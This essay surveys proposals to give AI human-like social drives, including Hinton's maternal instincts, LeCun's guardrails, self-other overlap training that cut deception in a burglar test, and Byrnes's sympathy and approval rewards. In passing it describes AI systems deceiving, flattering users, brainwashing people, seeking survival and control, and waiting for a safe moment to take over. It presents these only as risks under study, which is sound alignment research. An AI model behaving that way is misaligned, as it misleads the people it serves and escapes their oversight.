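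Sotala and Yampolskiy list human-like designs among the most promising long-term approaches, together with machines that learn human values. One reason, according to Mark Waser, is that we know our own kind of mind much better than the alternatives. He also warns that the resemblance could make us overlook dangers that our own limits, such as being unable to rewrite ourselves, protect us from. If a machine copied human sympathy faithfully, its sympathy might also weaken as it gained power, as people's tends to.

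### Machines as mothers

In the best-known current proposal, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, calls on developers to give AI maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). At a conference in August 2025, he predicted that intelligent agents would soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He proposes maternal instincts because a baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

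He explained the idea more fully that December, in an interview quoted in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones affect how she responds, and being nice to the baby is rewarding. Hinton wants an AI that similarly cares more about us than about itself. Such an AI could rewrite its code to stop caring but wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their instincts turned off because it would be bad for the baby. Sekatskaya reasons the same way about the Psychopathy Pill. If one AI mother turned against people, Hinton expects the others would restrain it.

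Hinton said he had held this view for only a few months, and in April 2026 he still called it "the best I can do here, so far," according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* (2026). By October he seemed less sure that the instinct would last. He questioned whether developers could make a protective disposition survive in a system that can change its own code, according to a news agency's report relayed in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). A week earlier, he had signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). Containment would at least be useful until someone knows how to build a protective instinct into AI.

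LeCun replied in August 2025 that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of "objective-driven AI", an idea of LeCun's own. midian182 quotes the post in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun would hardwire an AI so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, and many others would be simpler, such as not running people over. LeCun calls these guardrails the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. He had already called for built-in safeguards in 2019.

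The two proposals differ more than LeCun's reply suggests. Hinton thinks attempts to keep AI submissive will fail because it will be much smarter than we are. LeCun makes submission one of his main guardrails, and it can conflict with empathy. An assistant ordered to cheat a pensioner, for example, would have to disobey to act with empathy. Designers following LeCun's proposal would have to decide which guardrail takes priority and define empathy precisely enough to hardwire it.

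| Proposal | Drive | Towards whom | How to install it | What keeps it in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | Valuing long-term satisfaction | All humans | Reward function | Regulation |
| Mark Waser | Moral emotions such as guilt | All minds, including machines | Emotions beneath a fixed top goal | A bar on self-modification |
| Hinton | Maternal care | Humans | Not yet known | The AI's wish to keep caring, and other AIs |
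| LeCun | Empathy and submission | Humans | Hardwired objectives | The system's architecture |

Hinton offers no training method, and in December 2025 he said, "We will figure out how." He had said in August that he knew of nobody pursuing the approach, but an Indigenous-led startup in Edmonton, wâsikan kisêwâtisiwin, says it has been working on "matriarchal AI" since 2021. According to Tech Newsday's *Edmonton firm developing ‘matriarchal AI’ after Geoffrey Hinton calls for maternal instincts* (2025), its model emphasises fairness, accountability and inclusivity. Those aims could improve today's products, but they fall short of a drive that would restrain a superintelligence.

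### Does the comparison with mothers hold?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, agrees and adds that a machine that only simulates caring may stop when its incentives change.

Thagard's point is a strong objection to the idea that a machine could feel what a mother feels, but a weaker one to the hope that a machine could protect people, which requires only a motive with similar effects. Yoshida and Man's Possessor had no hormones, but it fed its helpless Partner once the Partner's distress lowered the Possessor's reward. Biology may still affect how long a motive lasts, because a mother can't easily change her hormones, while a machine may be able to edit whatever replaces them.

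Another objection is that human mothers don't rely on instinct alone. Harrison Dupré (2025) points out in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that many women don't bond with their babies immediately and that the bond often develops over time. This might even encourage engineers, because training could perhaps give a machine a bond that mothers also have to learn.

Social pressure is a more serious difficulty. Hinton has mentioned that it helps keep mothers caring for their babies. Harrison Dupré replies that such pressure isn't unique to motherhood, but it is no less important here. A mother is far stronger than her baby, but not stronger than the relatives, neighbours and courts that may step in if she neglects it. The example therefore doesn't show that a caring drive is enough when nobody can stop the carer. Hinton's other AI mothers would have to step in if one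 of them neglected people, and they could do so only if most of them had kept the drive.

Boran also calls the proposal sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Developers could partly answer this objection by speaking of parents instead of mothers. That would not address her other complaint, that a few companies build these systems and will make them serve the people who pay. A machine designed to care like a mother might therefore direct that care toward its owner.

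Kin selection favours a mother's care because her child carries her genes, but an AI shares no genes with people, so kin selection would not favour its helping them. Neglectful mothers also tended to leave fewer surviving children, which kept maternal care common, whereas a neglectful AI would leave fewer copies only if people controlled the copying.

Hinton wants AI to care more about us than about itself, and even a mother's relatedness to her child doesn't quite explain a drive that strong. Such an AI would accept a loss of 1 to give a person a benefit of 1. Hamilton's rule counts a benefit to a mother's child at only half, so in this simple model selection wouldn't favour her making the same sacrifice. Many mothers do feel more devotion than that, but the drive Hinton wants still goes beyond his evolutionary explanation for it.

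Animals sometimes care for young that aren't their own. McClelland (2016) notes in *Robotic Alloparenting* that this is widespread and benefits both the carers and the young. So care can evolve without parenthood, though it must still benefit the carer or its genes. The shard-theory reviewer pointed out that engineers don't have to reproduce the conditions in which a motive evolved. The lack of kinship is a good reason not to expect maternal care to arise or persist in AI by itself, but it doesn't show that people couldn't build it.

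Anyone building parental care into a machine would have to decide whom it should care for. Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* contrasts rats, whose mothers are attracted to pups in general, with sheep, whose mothers bond with a particular lamb. A mother rat normally ends up with her own young because she learns where her nest is. An AI with the rat's kind of care might look after anything that seemed human, including a program that imitated a person in distress. An AI with the sheep's kind might devote itself to one user or company, which is the attachment that worried Sotala.

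Even a well-aimed maternal drive could make an AI overprotective. A baby influences its mother by crying, but she decides when it sleeps and where it may crawl. Boran recalls Hinton's suggestion that a superintelligence could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering the equivalent of sweets. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li disagrees with Hinton's framing and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small rooms while a machine provides everything they need. A caring AI that put safety first might lead to a similar life.

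Hinton answers that good mothers want their children to develop. In a slide from April 2026, he described an AI that wants people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". But human parents usually hand over control because the child grows up. People would never catch up with this AI, so it might never see a reason to let them decide for themselves. With a safer drive, the machine would also give weight to what people want, as Carlsmith's nice agents do, even when it is sure that it knows better.

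### Training a model to represent others as it represents itself

Researchers have tested one method inspired by empathy. Some of the same brain areas respond when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried to produce a similar overlap in language models. They hoped that a model would be less likely to deceive others if it represented them more as it represents itself.

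Their training, called self-other overlap, uses pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model and the other about someone else. The researchers compare the numbers that each prompt produces at a chosen point inside the network. Training then changes the model's weights to bring the two sets of numbers closer together, which doesn't require anyone to label answers as honest or dishonest. If three of the numbers are 2, 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 1, 2 and 1 for the second, the average squared difference is (1 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 1.7, and training pushes this towards 0.

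In the main test, a burglar wants to steal the more valuable of two items in different rooms, and the model recommends a room. The researchers counted a recommendation as deceptive if it sent the burglar to the less valuable one. The smallest of the three models, Mistral 7B, deceived the burglar in 73.6 per cent of its answers before the training and 17.2 per cent after. The rate fell from 100 to 9.3 per cent for Gemma 2 27B and from 100 to 2.7 per cent for CalmeRys 78B. The models' general abilities changed little. The method also reduced deception among simple agents trained by reinforcement learning.

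These are large effects for such a simple procedure, but it is unclear what the models learned. Most people would think it right to mislead a burglar, so the test measures honesty rather than kindness, and an honest answer harms the owner of the valuables. The effects also have a possible explanation that involves no concern for anyone. If asked which room it would enter to get the expensive item for itself, a model would name the room that contained it. After training to process questions about others as if they were about itself, it may name the same room for the burglar.

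Overlap can also go too far, because a useful assistant has to remember that other people know less than it does about some things and want different things than it does. Mohamed and colleagues' agents mostly avoided this problem because they all had the same tastes. Overlap might extend a model's concern for itself to other people, but this would have little effect if the model has little concern for itself, and it isn't obvious that models have much.

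Later training can change self-other overlap, unlike Waser's locked emotions, because the overlap lies in ordinary weights. If developers then rewarded a model for winning negotiations, it might learn again to distinguish between itself and its opponent, because doing so would raise its score.

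## How would a reward modelled on human sympathy and pride work?

Steven Byrnes wants to build social drives into the reward function, which is more durable than a model's weights because it keeps scoring the system for as long as it learns. He has worked on this for years, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is his fullest account of how it might work in a machine, though he calls it a mess of connected ideas and has no finished plan.

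### What kind of AI is this for?

Byrnes assumes somebody discovers how the human brain produces intelligence, builds an AI on the same principles and asks him what reward function to give it. This "brain-like" AI would build a model of the world, use it to imagine plans, and learn from rewards which plans seem promising. Programmers could write any reward function they liked, and Byrnes considers this by far their best opportunity to influence what the AI comes to want.

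Byrnes also assumes that the AI is already powerful and pursues reward with no concern for people, and that attempts to pause AI have failed. He assumes it needs little computing power, so other groups will probably build their own within a year or two at most. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction even if people had his ideas, and he is looking for the least hopeless plan.

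Unlike today's language models, Byrnes's AI would get its motives mainly from reward, so its designers couldn't rely on imitation of human text to make it behave well. It would also keep learning for as long as it ran, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes describes a culture clash over this difference. Some researchers expect powerful future AIs to pursue their goals ruthlessly, and others reply that neither people nor language models behave that way. One commenter objected that developers already build sophisticated systems that aren't "scary maximizers". That is good evidence about language models but weak evidence about a system that learns its motives from reward. Byrnes's programme matters only if someone builds such a system, and he counts LeCun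 among the people trying.

### How can a reward respond to a friend's sadness?

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and issues rewards, such as for eating when hungry. In an AI, the reward function would serve the same role as the Steering Subsystem.

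Social rewards are harder to build than a reward for eating. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you're stupid. To feel hurt, you need concepts of Rita, of politics and of what people imply without saying it. You learned these concepts during your life, and your brain stores them as unlabelled patterns. Your genes can't specify in advance which pattern will mean "Rita thinks I'm stupid", yet that pattern has to set off an innate reaction. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, and an engineer would face it too, because an AI's concept of "my friend is sad" would be stored somewhere among billions of learned numbers.

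Goslings show how a brain might solve a simple case. They become attached to a conspicuous object that they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that an innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like and trains a predictor to recognise that particular object. The predictor then permanently stops learning, and the gosling's brain rewards it for staying close to whatever the predictor recognises. That object is nearly always the gosling's mother, but it can be a boot or a box.

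Human sympathy takes more machinery. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes first published in 2024, proposes four ingredients:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means roughly "I'm thinking about a person".
2. Predictors learn which thoughts go with that signal and can then switch it on by themselves. That is why you can feel for a friend in another city, much as you can take fright when someone tells you there is a spider behind you.
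3. The brain controls what these predictors learn from. If a spider appears while you're daydreaming about Taylor Swift, your attention jumps to the spider, so you learn to fear spiders and not Taylor Swift.
4. Other predictors learn to recognise your own feelings, but only while you're paying attention to your body. When the "person" signal comes on, that attention lapses for a fraction of a second. Any feeling in your thoughts at that moment probably belongs to the other person, and the Steering Subsystem can treat it that way.

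The last ingredient solves the problem. Suppose you see your friend Zoe crying. Your concept of Zoe activates your concept of sadness, which triggers a predictor that learned from your own sadness. The Steering Subsystem then receives a signal it can use, without having to contain any information about Zoe, tears or friendship.

Two innate settings then determine the reward. One represents how far the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the other how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. Very roughly,

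reward = stakes × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

If Zoe is a friend (+1), the stakes are 2 and her apparent pleasure is −3, the reward is −6. That is unpleasant, so you have a reason to cheer her up. If she is an enemy (−1), the reward is +6, and you enjoy her misery.

Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors and fairly confident about the role of attention, but he calls the circuit that combines them speculative and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. A commenter on *Social drives 1* (2025) raised awkward cases, such as admiration for a rival, and worried that Byrnes was adding parts to the model to fit each one. The commenter proposed experiments, but Byrnes doubted that they could settle anything because he could easily explain either result.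 Such experiments therefore can't yet support the theory.

Other people's work addresses only parts of Byrnes's account. A commenter on the essay about Rita suggested that young children might learn to fear strangers without an innate circuit for that fear. Cadenas (2023) argues in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* that social approval and disapproval have played a part in cultural evolution since early in human history. This supports the idea that approval works as a reward, but not Byrnes's account of the neurons behind it.

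Engineers could use the design even if the brain works differently. Byrnes points out that the Wright brothers learned a lot from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird. But the design is attractive largely because people with these drives sometimes turn out kind. If human kindness comes from some other mechanism, it isn't evidence that this design would make an AI kind.

### Four rewards and one lie

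Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about the agent.

| Reward | The other person | What the agent finds rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend | The friend feels good |
| Approval Reward | A friend who is thinking about the agent | The friend feels good about the agent |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy | The enemy suffers |
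| Provocation Reward | An enemy who is thinking about the agent | The agent upsets the enemy |

One circuit can produce both sympathy and a wish for approval. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who looks you in the eye is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want people to feel good about you.

Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a café and asks an AI to check her figures. They don't add up, but she is excited, and the AI could please her by saying they do.

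An AI with only Sympathy Reward would weigh her pleasure now against her distress when the café fails. If it looked far enough ahead, it would probably tell her the truth. But it wouldn't value honesty for its own sake, so it would lie whenever a lie left her happier overall, for instance if she were dying and would never open the café.

Approval Reward can push the AI toward both flattery and honesty. The user will like the AI more if it praises her plan, so the reward encourages flattery. She will be angry if she later discovers that the praise was a lie, but that only gives the AI a reason to hide it well. To encourage honesty, Byrnes relies on Approval Reward also responding to imagined reactions.

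If your brain punished you only while a spider was in view, he argues, you could feel better by closing your eyes, so the thought of a nearby spider has to be unpleasant too. In the same way, you can get a little Approval Reward by imagining how you look to someone you admire. *Social drives 2* (2025) suggests that people may do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and that we call the resulting feeling pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can feel proud of wearing them even when those friends aren't around.

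*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) applies the idea to lying. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so it feels bad right away, even if the trick would work, and Alex is less likely to carry it out. An AI with this kind of pride would feel the same reluctance about lying to the café owner, even if she would never find out.

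Byrnes is adapting an older idea of Paul Christiano's. An agent that wants as much future approval as possible has a reason to deceive or brainwash the person who gives it, but an agent that judges each plan by imagining what that person would think of it now does not. Byrnes takes two difficulties from a 2018 analysis by the AI researcher Abram Demski. The imagined person may come to differ from the real one, and may be unable to judge a plan that depends on science nobody has invented yet. Commenters added that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good, and that an AI might seek the approval of other AIs. Byrnes replied to the first point that he was describing something brains can do and didn't yet have a plan.

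The hostile rewards would make matters worse. If the AI regarded the café owner as an enemy, Schadenfreude Reward would make it want her to go bankrupt, and lying to her would help bring that about. Provocation Reward would encourage it to mock her plan, or to lie and then make sure she found out.

Byrnes would therefore leave both out, by making the AI's friendliness setting always positive. The AI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But the AI is supposed to recognise other people's feelings using predictors trained on its own feelings, so an AI that had never felt spite might be bad at recognising it. Byrnes thinks the AI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* doubts that designers could keep the friendly half without the hostile half, since the processes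 that create allies probably create adversaries too.

Leaving out hostility might also make the AI less willing to enforce norms. Another commenter asked how a wish for approval could have led people to start punishing wrongdoers, since nobody would approve of punishment until it was a familiar sign of good values. Byrnes answered that punishment may have begun with plain anger at people who made one's life worse. An AI without anger would lack that starting point, although it could learn the custom from people.

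### Why isn't sympathy enough?

Sympathy Reward produces a desire for outcomes in which people feel more pleasure and less displeasure. A powerful AI with only this desire might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel bliss. Hibbard withdrew his plan over a similar danger. Byrnes doesn't consider such a future the worst possible, but he wants people to be able to go on living normal lives if they choose.

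Byrnes sees traces of the same desire in humans. Sympathy gives us some motivation to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to rescue people from struggles they find meaningful. He also cites the history of lobotomies as an example. Byrnes thinks we usually don't do such things because Approval Reward outweighs this motivation. It produces desires about our own conduct, such as wanting to be someone who respects other people's wishes, and a person with that self-image would be ashamed to drug a friend.

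Pride restrains an agent in this way only if the people it admires value restraint. *Social drives 2* notes that the norms people follow to win approval can favour honesty or ruthlessness, depending on whom they look up to. It also explains that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers because approval feels good, they can choose their company, and those around them are especially keen to please them. A powerful AI could likewise seek out people who applauded whatever it did.

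### Whom would it care about?

Byrnes describes three ways an AI with both rewards might fail. One is that it could care too little about some beings or too much about others. People have often been indifferent to the suffering of slaves, for example. An AI that felt sympathy for teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed. Byrnes thinks Blake Lemoine made that kind of mistake when he tried to help LaMDA, a Google language model.

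Sympathy itself can narrow the circle. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and helping is only one way to stop the unpleasantness. *Social drives 1* lists five others:

- paying no attention to the sufferer
- ceasing to see them as a person
- coming to see them as an enemy
- deciding that they don't matter much
- believing that they are really fine

Fixing the friendliness setting would prevent the AI from seeing anyone as an enemy, but the other four would still be open to it. An AI that had made somebody miserable could be rewarded for convincing itself that they were happy. Byrnes thinks pride partly counteracts this in people, because they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate.

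In an AI, he would train detectors to respond to human faces and speech. He leans towards tuning them to people but not animals, and relying on people's wish to see animals treated well. But he says people mostly have that wish when it requires no sacrifice, so this would give farm animals little protection.

A commenter described a less obvious failure, in which the AI cares about everyone but much less about those far away, geographically or ideologically. It might then devote itself to one country's security. How quickly concern fell with distance would matter a great deal. If it fell with the inverse square of distance, someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much, and with the inverse fourth power, a ten-thousandth as much.

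### Would it stay honest if nobody could catch it?

Byrnes went back and forth longest on whether good conduct can survive the power imbalance between people and a superintelligence. He writes the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who both express his doubts.

The pessimist argues from Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, because discovery always seems at least slightly possible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could conceivably detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. If it also wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they adored it even more.

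The optimist replies that this gets the motive wrong. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing if he is sure he is right. So he mainly dreads failing to be an honest and correct person. People also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't gain anything by brainwashing a cartoon character.

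The pessimist answers that pride may need occasional contact with real approval and exposure. People do start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is weak evidence, since even the optimist admits that he never had absolute power. A better reply is that designers might find out why humans need this contact and change the cause in the AI.

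*Social drives 2* compares shame to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. People will feel anxious even if they are certain the spider can't get out, and knowing that nobody will find out doesn't immediately switch off shame. But Byrnes claims this only for the short term. After a year on the box, most people would probably calm down, and an AI that kept learning might lose its shame after thousands of undetected lies.

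A commenter on *Social drives 1* objected that people report guilt even when they are confident that nobody will know, which seems to support the optimist. Byrnes answered that such people may still feel, at a gut level, that discovery is possible. If so, the pessimist is right about private guilt at least. Another commenter similarly suggested that Byrnes's willingness to disagree with people may include an expectation that they will eventually agree with him.

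Fear of risk would be no substitute for pride. Byrnes warns that an AI that was merely afraid of discovery would wait until it had a really good plan. A third commenter was more hopeful, arguing that risk-averse AIs would prefer a small, safe payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes tested this with an example in which people need an AI's advice to stop a rival company's dangerous AI. If they ignore honest advice, the result is as disastrous for the AI as a failed rebellion. If a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, honest advice can be the better choice for the AI only when people are more than 50 per cent likely to follow it. Flattering but useless advice might be even more attractive, because it brings a guaranteed payment before the disaster. The commenter accepted that this was a real flaw but thought people could avoid it by letting such AIs act without supervision.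 Byrnes replied that an unsupervised AI could take what it wanted without any risk, so its caution would no longer protect anyone.

The evidence seems to support little more than Byrnes's conclusion that such pride can survive but won't do so automatically. Every human whose honesty we might study grew up weaker than the adults around them and has never been completely free of other people's power. Designers could give an AI a similar childhood, but no human example shows how it would behave if it later became free of that power.

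### Would desires about outcomes win in the end?

The remaining failure is that the AI's wish for bliss could slowly override its pride in good conduct. The pessimist imagines an AI that wants a universe full of pleasure and also wants to respect society's norms. It breaks no norm, but its influence gradually changes the norms until people accept the future it wanted. This could happen without a conscious plan, just as human culture drifts without anyone directing it.

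The optimist objects that this treats pride as short-sighted. An AI that took pride in respecting people could notice that it was steering their culture, disapprove and stop. Human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AI could plan ahead. The pessimist thinks this contradicts the optimist's claim that pride is safe because it isn't about future outcomes. The optimist answers that a person can care about their whole life, including how they act now and what they leave behind. The pessimist points out that these concerns will still sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees which will prevail.

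The optimist then argues more generally that there should be a range of intermediate strengths at which Sympathy Reward influences the AI without overriding everything else. If it were extremely strong, the AI would force bliss on everyone, and if it were extremely weak, the reward would have no effect. Byrnes accepts that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

The right balance between sympathy and pride might also change as the AI gained power. Suppose its pride counts 100 against drugging people without their consent, and each person's extra pleasure counts 1 in favour. It would leave a family of four alone but drug a city, unless its shame also grew with the number of victims. It might help to copy a flaw in human sympathy, which is that people's compassion hardly increases with the number of sufferers. An AI with the same flaw would be less tempted by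 the chance to please billions at once.

Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible in practice but that his pessimist was wrong to think it unavoidable.

### Where would its pride come from?

Since so much depends on pride, designers would want to control what the AI was proud of. Byrnes describes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think wine is wonderful, so he takes it up to win their approval and comes to be proud of it. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste, then warms to other wine enthusiasts and wants to be the kind of person they would admire.

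The person-first route lets designers choose whose approval the AI wants, but not what it does to get that approval. Suppose they choose Hugh. The AI will sometimes please him by being honest and sometimes by only seeming honest, and the only thing all its successes have in common is his approval. Byrnes also expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh reacts at once to how it comes across. With the café owner, such an AI might sound frank and still tell her what she hoped to hear.

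Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route, which starts from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These alone would make the AI curious but not honest. He thinks that in people like him they grow into pride in finding things out and explaining them truthfully to others. An AI with that pride would dislike telling the café owner that bad figures were good.

How curiosity turns into honesty is the least certain part. *Social drives 2* describes an eight-year-old who begged an uninterested adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game, and was delighted when the adult gave in. Byrnes used to think such behaviour came from a mistaken belief that other people share one's interests. A very intelligent AI would soon correct that belief and lose the motive. He now suspects that thoughts about one's own excitement and thoughts about other people's feelings interfere with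 each other in the brain, which could last even in a mind without false beliefs. But he says he is still quite uncertain, and the proposal depends heavily on the answer, because plenty of people, such as good spies, love discovering things and are happy to mislead others about what they have found.

Byrnes would use this AI to work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AIs, and to tell people its conclusions, including unwelcome ones. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He prefers it to an AI that just wants to be helpful, which would tend to flatter because most people don't think it kind or helpful to keep pressing a disagreement. He admits that he is drawn to a machine like himself and that he expects even this plan to fail. His pessimist finds it terrifying to depend on such a convoluted mechanism, while his optimist hopes it is a special case of something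 simpler that nobody has found yet.

### What would engineers have to build?

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three ingredients for putting these rewards into an AI:

- The AI needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can identify. Designers could give the AI emotions of its own and copy the brain's method. Or they could let it watch people until it formed the concepts, then search its network for them and label them. Byrnes leans towards searching the network, and he thinks writing the concepts by hand probably wouldn't work.
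- The AI has to use these concepts when it thinks about people. Designers could use ordinary face and speech detectors to tell when a person is present, and reward the AI for paying attention to people.
- Those thoughts have to set off Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The AI could learn sympathy by watching a lot of YouTube. To learn about approval, it would need to talk with real people who reacted to it.

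In the last step, designers could use a video classifier to choose whom the AI admires. This would give the designers considerable power, since an AI that admired only its company's executives might be proud of serving them.

Even with all three ingredients, Byrnes faces two dilemmas. One is whether the AI's gut reactions should keep changing. For example, people might train its sense of shame by labelling its statements honest or dishonest. If the training never stops, the AI may eventually invent forms of persuasion so subtle that people label them honest, and it will learn to feel proud of them. If the training stops early, the AI's understanding of the world will keep developing, and its old reactions may no longer fit its new concepts. A gosling's brain stops this kind of learning early, which is why a gosling that imprints on a boot can keep following it throughout its youth.

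The other dilemma is whether to lock in any values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If designers don't, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. If they do, they rule out moral progress and build something that may break when the world changes.

Byrnes finds all of these options hard to accept, but he points out that humanity would face the same dilemmas without AI. On balance, he would let the AI's reactions and values keep changing, as people's do, and he hopes the AI would use its foresight to protect the values that mattered to it. A commenter suggested a similar AI that would predict where a series of changes to itself would lead and refuse them if they would end in torture. Both proposals require the AI to care about the right things before it starts making these choices, because it would protect bad values just as carefully.

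## Does the origin of human ethics tell us what a machine should value?

Designers who have to decide which of an AI's values to lock in need a view of what it ought to value. They can't get that from a forecast of what it will want. Some writers look for the answer in evolution, since moral feelings and rules helped our ancestors live together. Others think the same history is a reason to distrust human values.

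### Can ethics be derived from evolution?

Mark Waser thinks evolution and economics together provide a foundation for ethics that holds for any intelligent being. Evolution has tested the human moral sense on a vast scale, which Waser takes as evidence that it is good for us, even when our reasoning suggests otherwise. He borrows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality by its function, which is to "suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". The economic part is a list of things that help almost any agent get what it wants, such as survival, efficiency, protection against fraud and membership of a community. Waser would judge an action by how it affects other individuals' chances of getting these things.

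Much of Waser's list could have come from Omohundro, whose chess robot wants to survive and use resources well because both help it play chess. Economics explains why the robot would want these things for itself, but not why it should want them for anyone else. Without that second explanation, the list isn't a moral theory.

In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers gives a more cautious account that relies more on culture than on genes. He describes ethics as knowledge that a society accumulates and passes on, like knowledge of how to prepare food. People learn it imperfectly, by imitation and teaching, and some of the resulting variations spread while others die out. Ethical rules show people how to be trustworthy and how to recognise who else is. People who trust each other are willing to work together, and they produce more that way than they could separately.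 A society with more resources is then more likely to thrive in later generations. Trust also saves effort. For example, drivers go through a green light without stopping to check because they trust strangers on the other road to obey the red one.

Kuipers warns that a decision-maker using a badly chosen game-theory model can destroy this trust. Suppose an AI buys parts for a company and can gain 10 by breaking a promise to a supplier. If its model covers only the current deal, it will break the promise, even if the company would have gained 5 from each of the next ten deals with that supplier. Other suppliers may hear of it and become warier. This is a good reason to include trust in the model, but only for a company that needs suppliers. Kuipers also says that ethics has functions other than supporting trust and cooperation.

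Both accounts explain what morality does, which is not enough to show that anyone ought to follow it. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume noticed that moral writers moved from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The statement "sharing food helped groups survive" doesn't imply "people should share food" unless we add that people should do whatever helped groups survive. That premise is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that killing stepchildren is probably an adaptation in some species. If it turned out to be one in humans too, that wouldn't give anyone a reason to do it. Similarly, a society of slaveholders might trust one another, cooperate and prosper for centuries, but that wouldn't make slavery right.

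Waser answers that intention closes Hume's gap. Someone who intends to live in a cooperative society has a reason to do what makes cooperation possible, just as someone who intends to bake bread has a reason to light the oven. This is true, but it gives no reason to a machine without that intention. Waser also relies on evolution selectively. He accepts that humans evolved to deceive themselves so that they could cheat and get away with it. If evolution's long test shows that our moral sense is good, it shows the same about our self-deception, so he must be using some other standard to tell them apart.

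*AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) also starts from the idea that ethics evolved to make cooperation stable. It proposes institutions that would make ethical behaviour the winning strategy for AIs. It argues that an AI should choose actions that succeed in competition, respect moral constraints and keep humans and AIs dependent on each other. Listing the moral constraints separately is sensible, but this implies that success in competition doesn't tell us what they are.

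### Does evolution give us reason to doubt our values?

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad adapt this example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024). In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce argues that we similarly have moral beliefs because a capacity for moral judgement helped our ancestors cooperate, and that this explanation works whether or not any of the beliefs are true.

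Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. In its general form, it runs:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.
3. So we aren't justified in thinking that our values are correct.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street uses a version of the argument against realists, who believe that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. She notes that people almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that receiving a favour is a reason to return it. Theories of kin selection and reciprocity predict such judgements. She suggests that if we had evolved more like social insects, we might see our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community.

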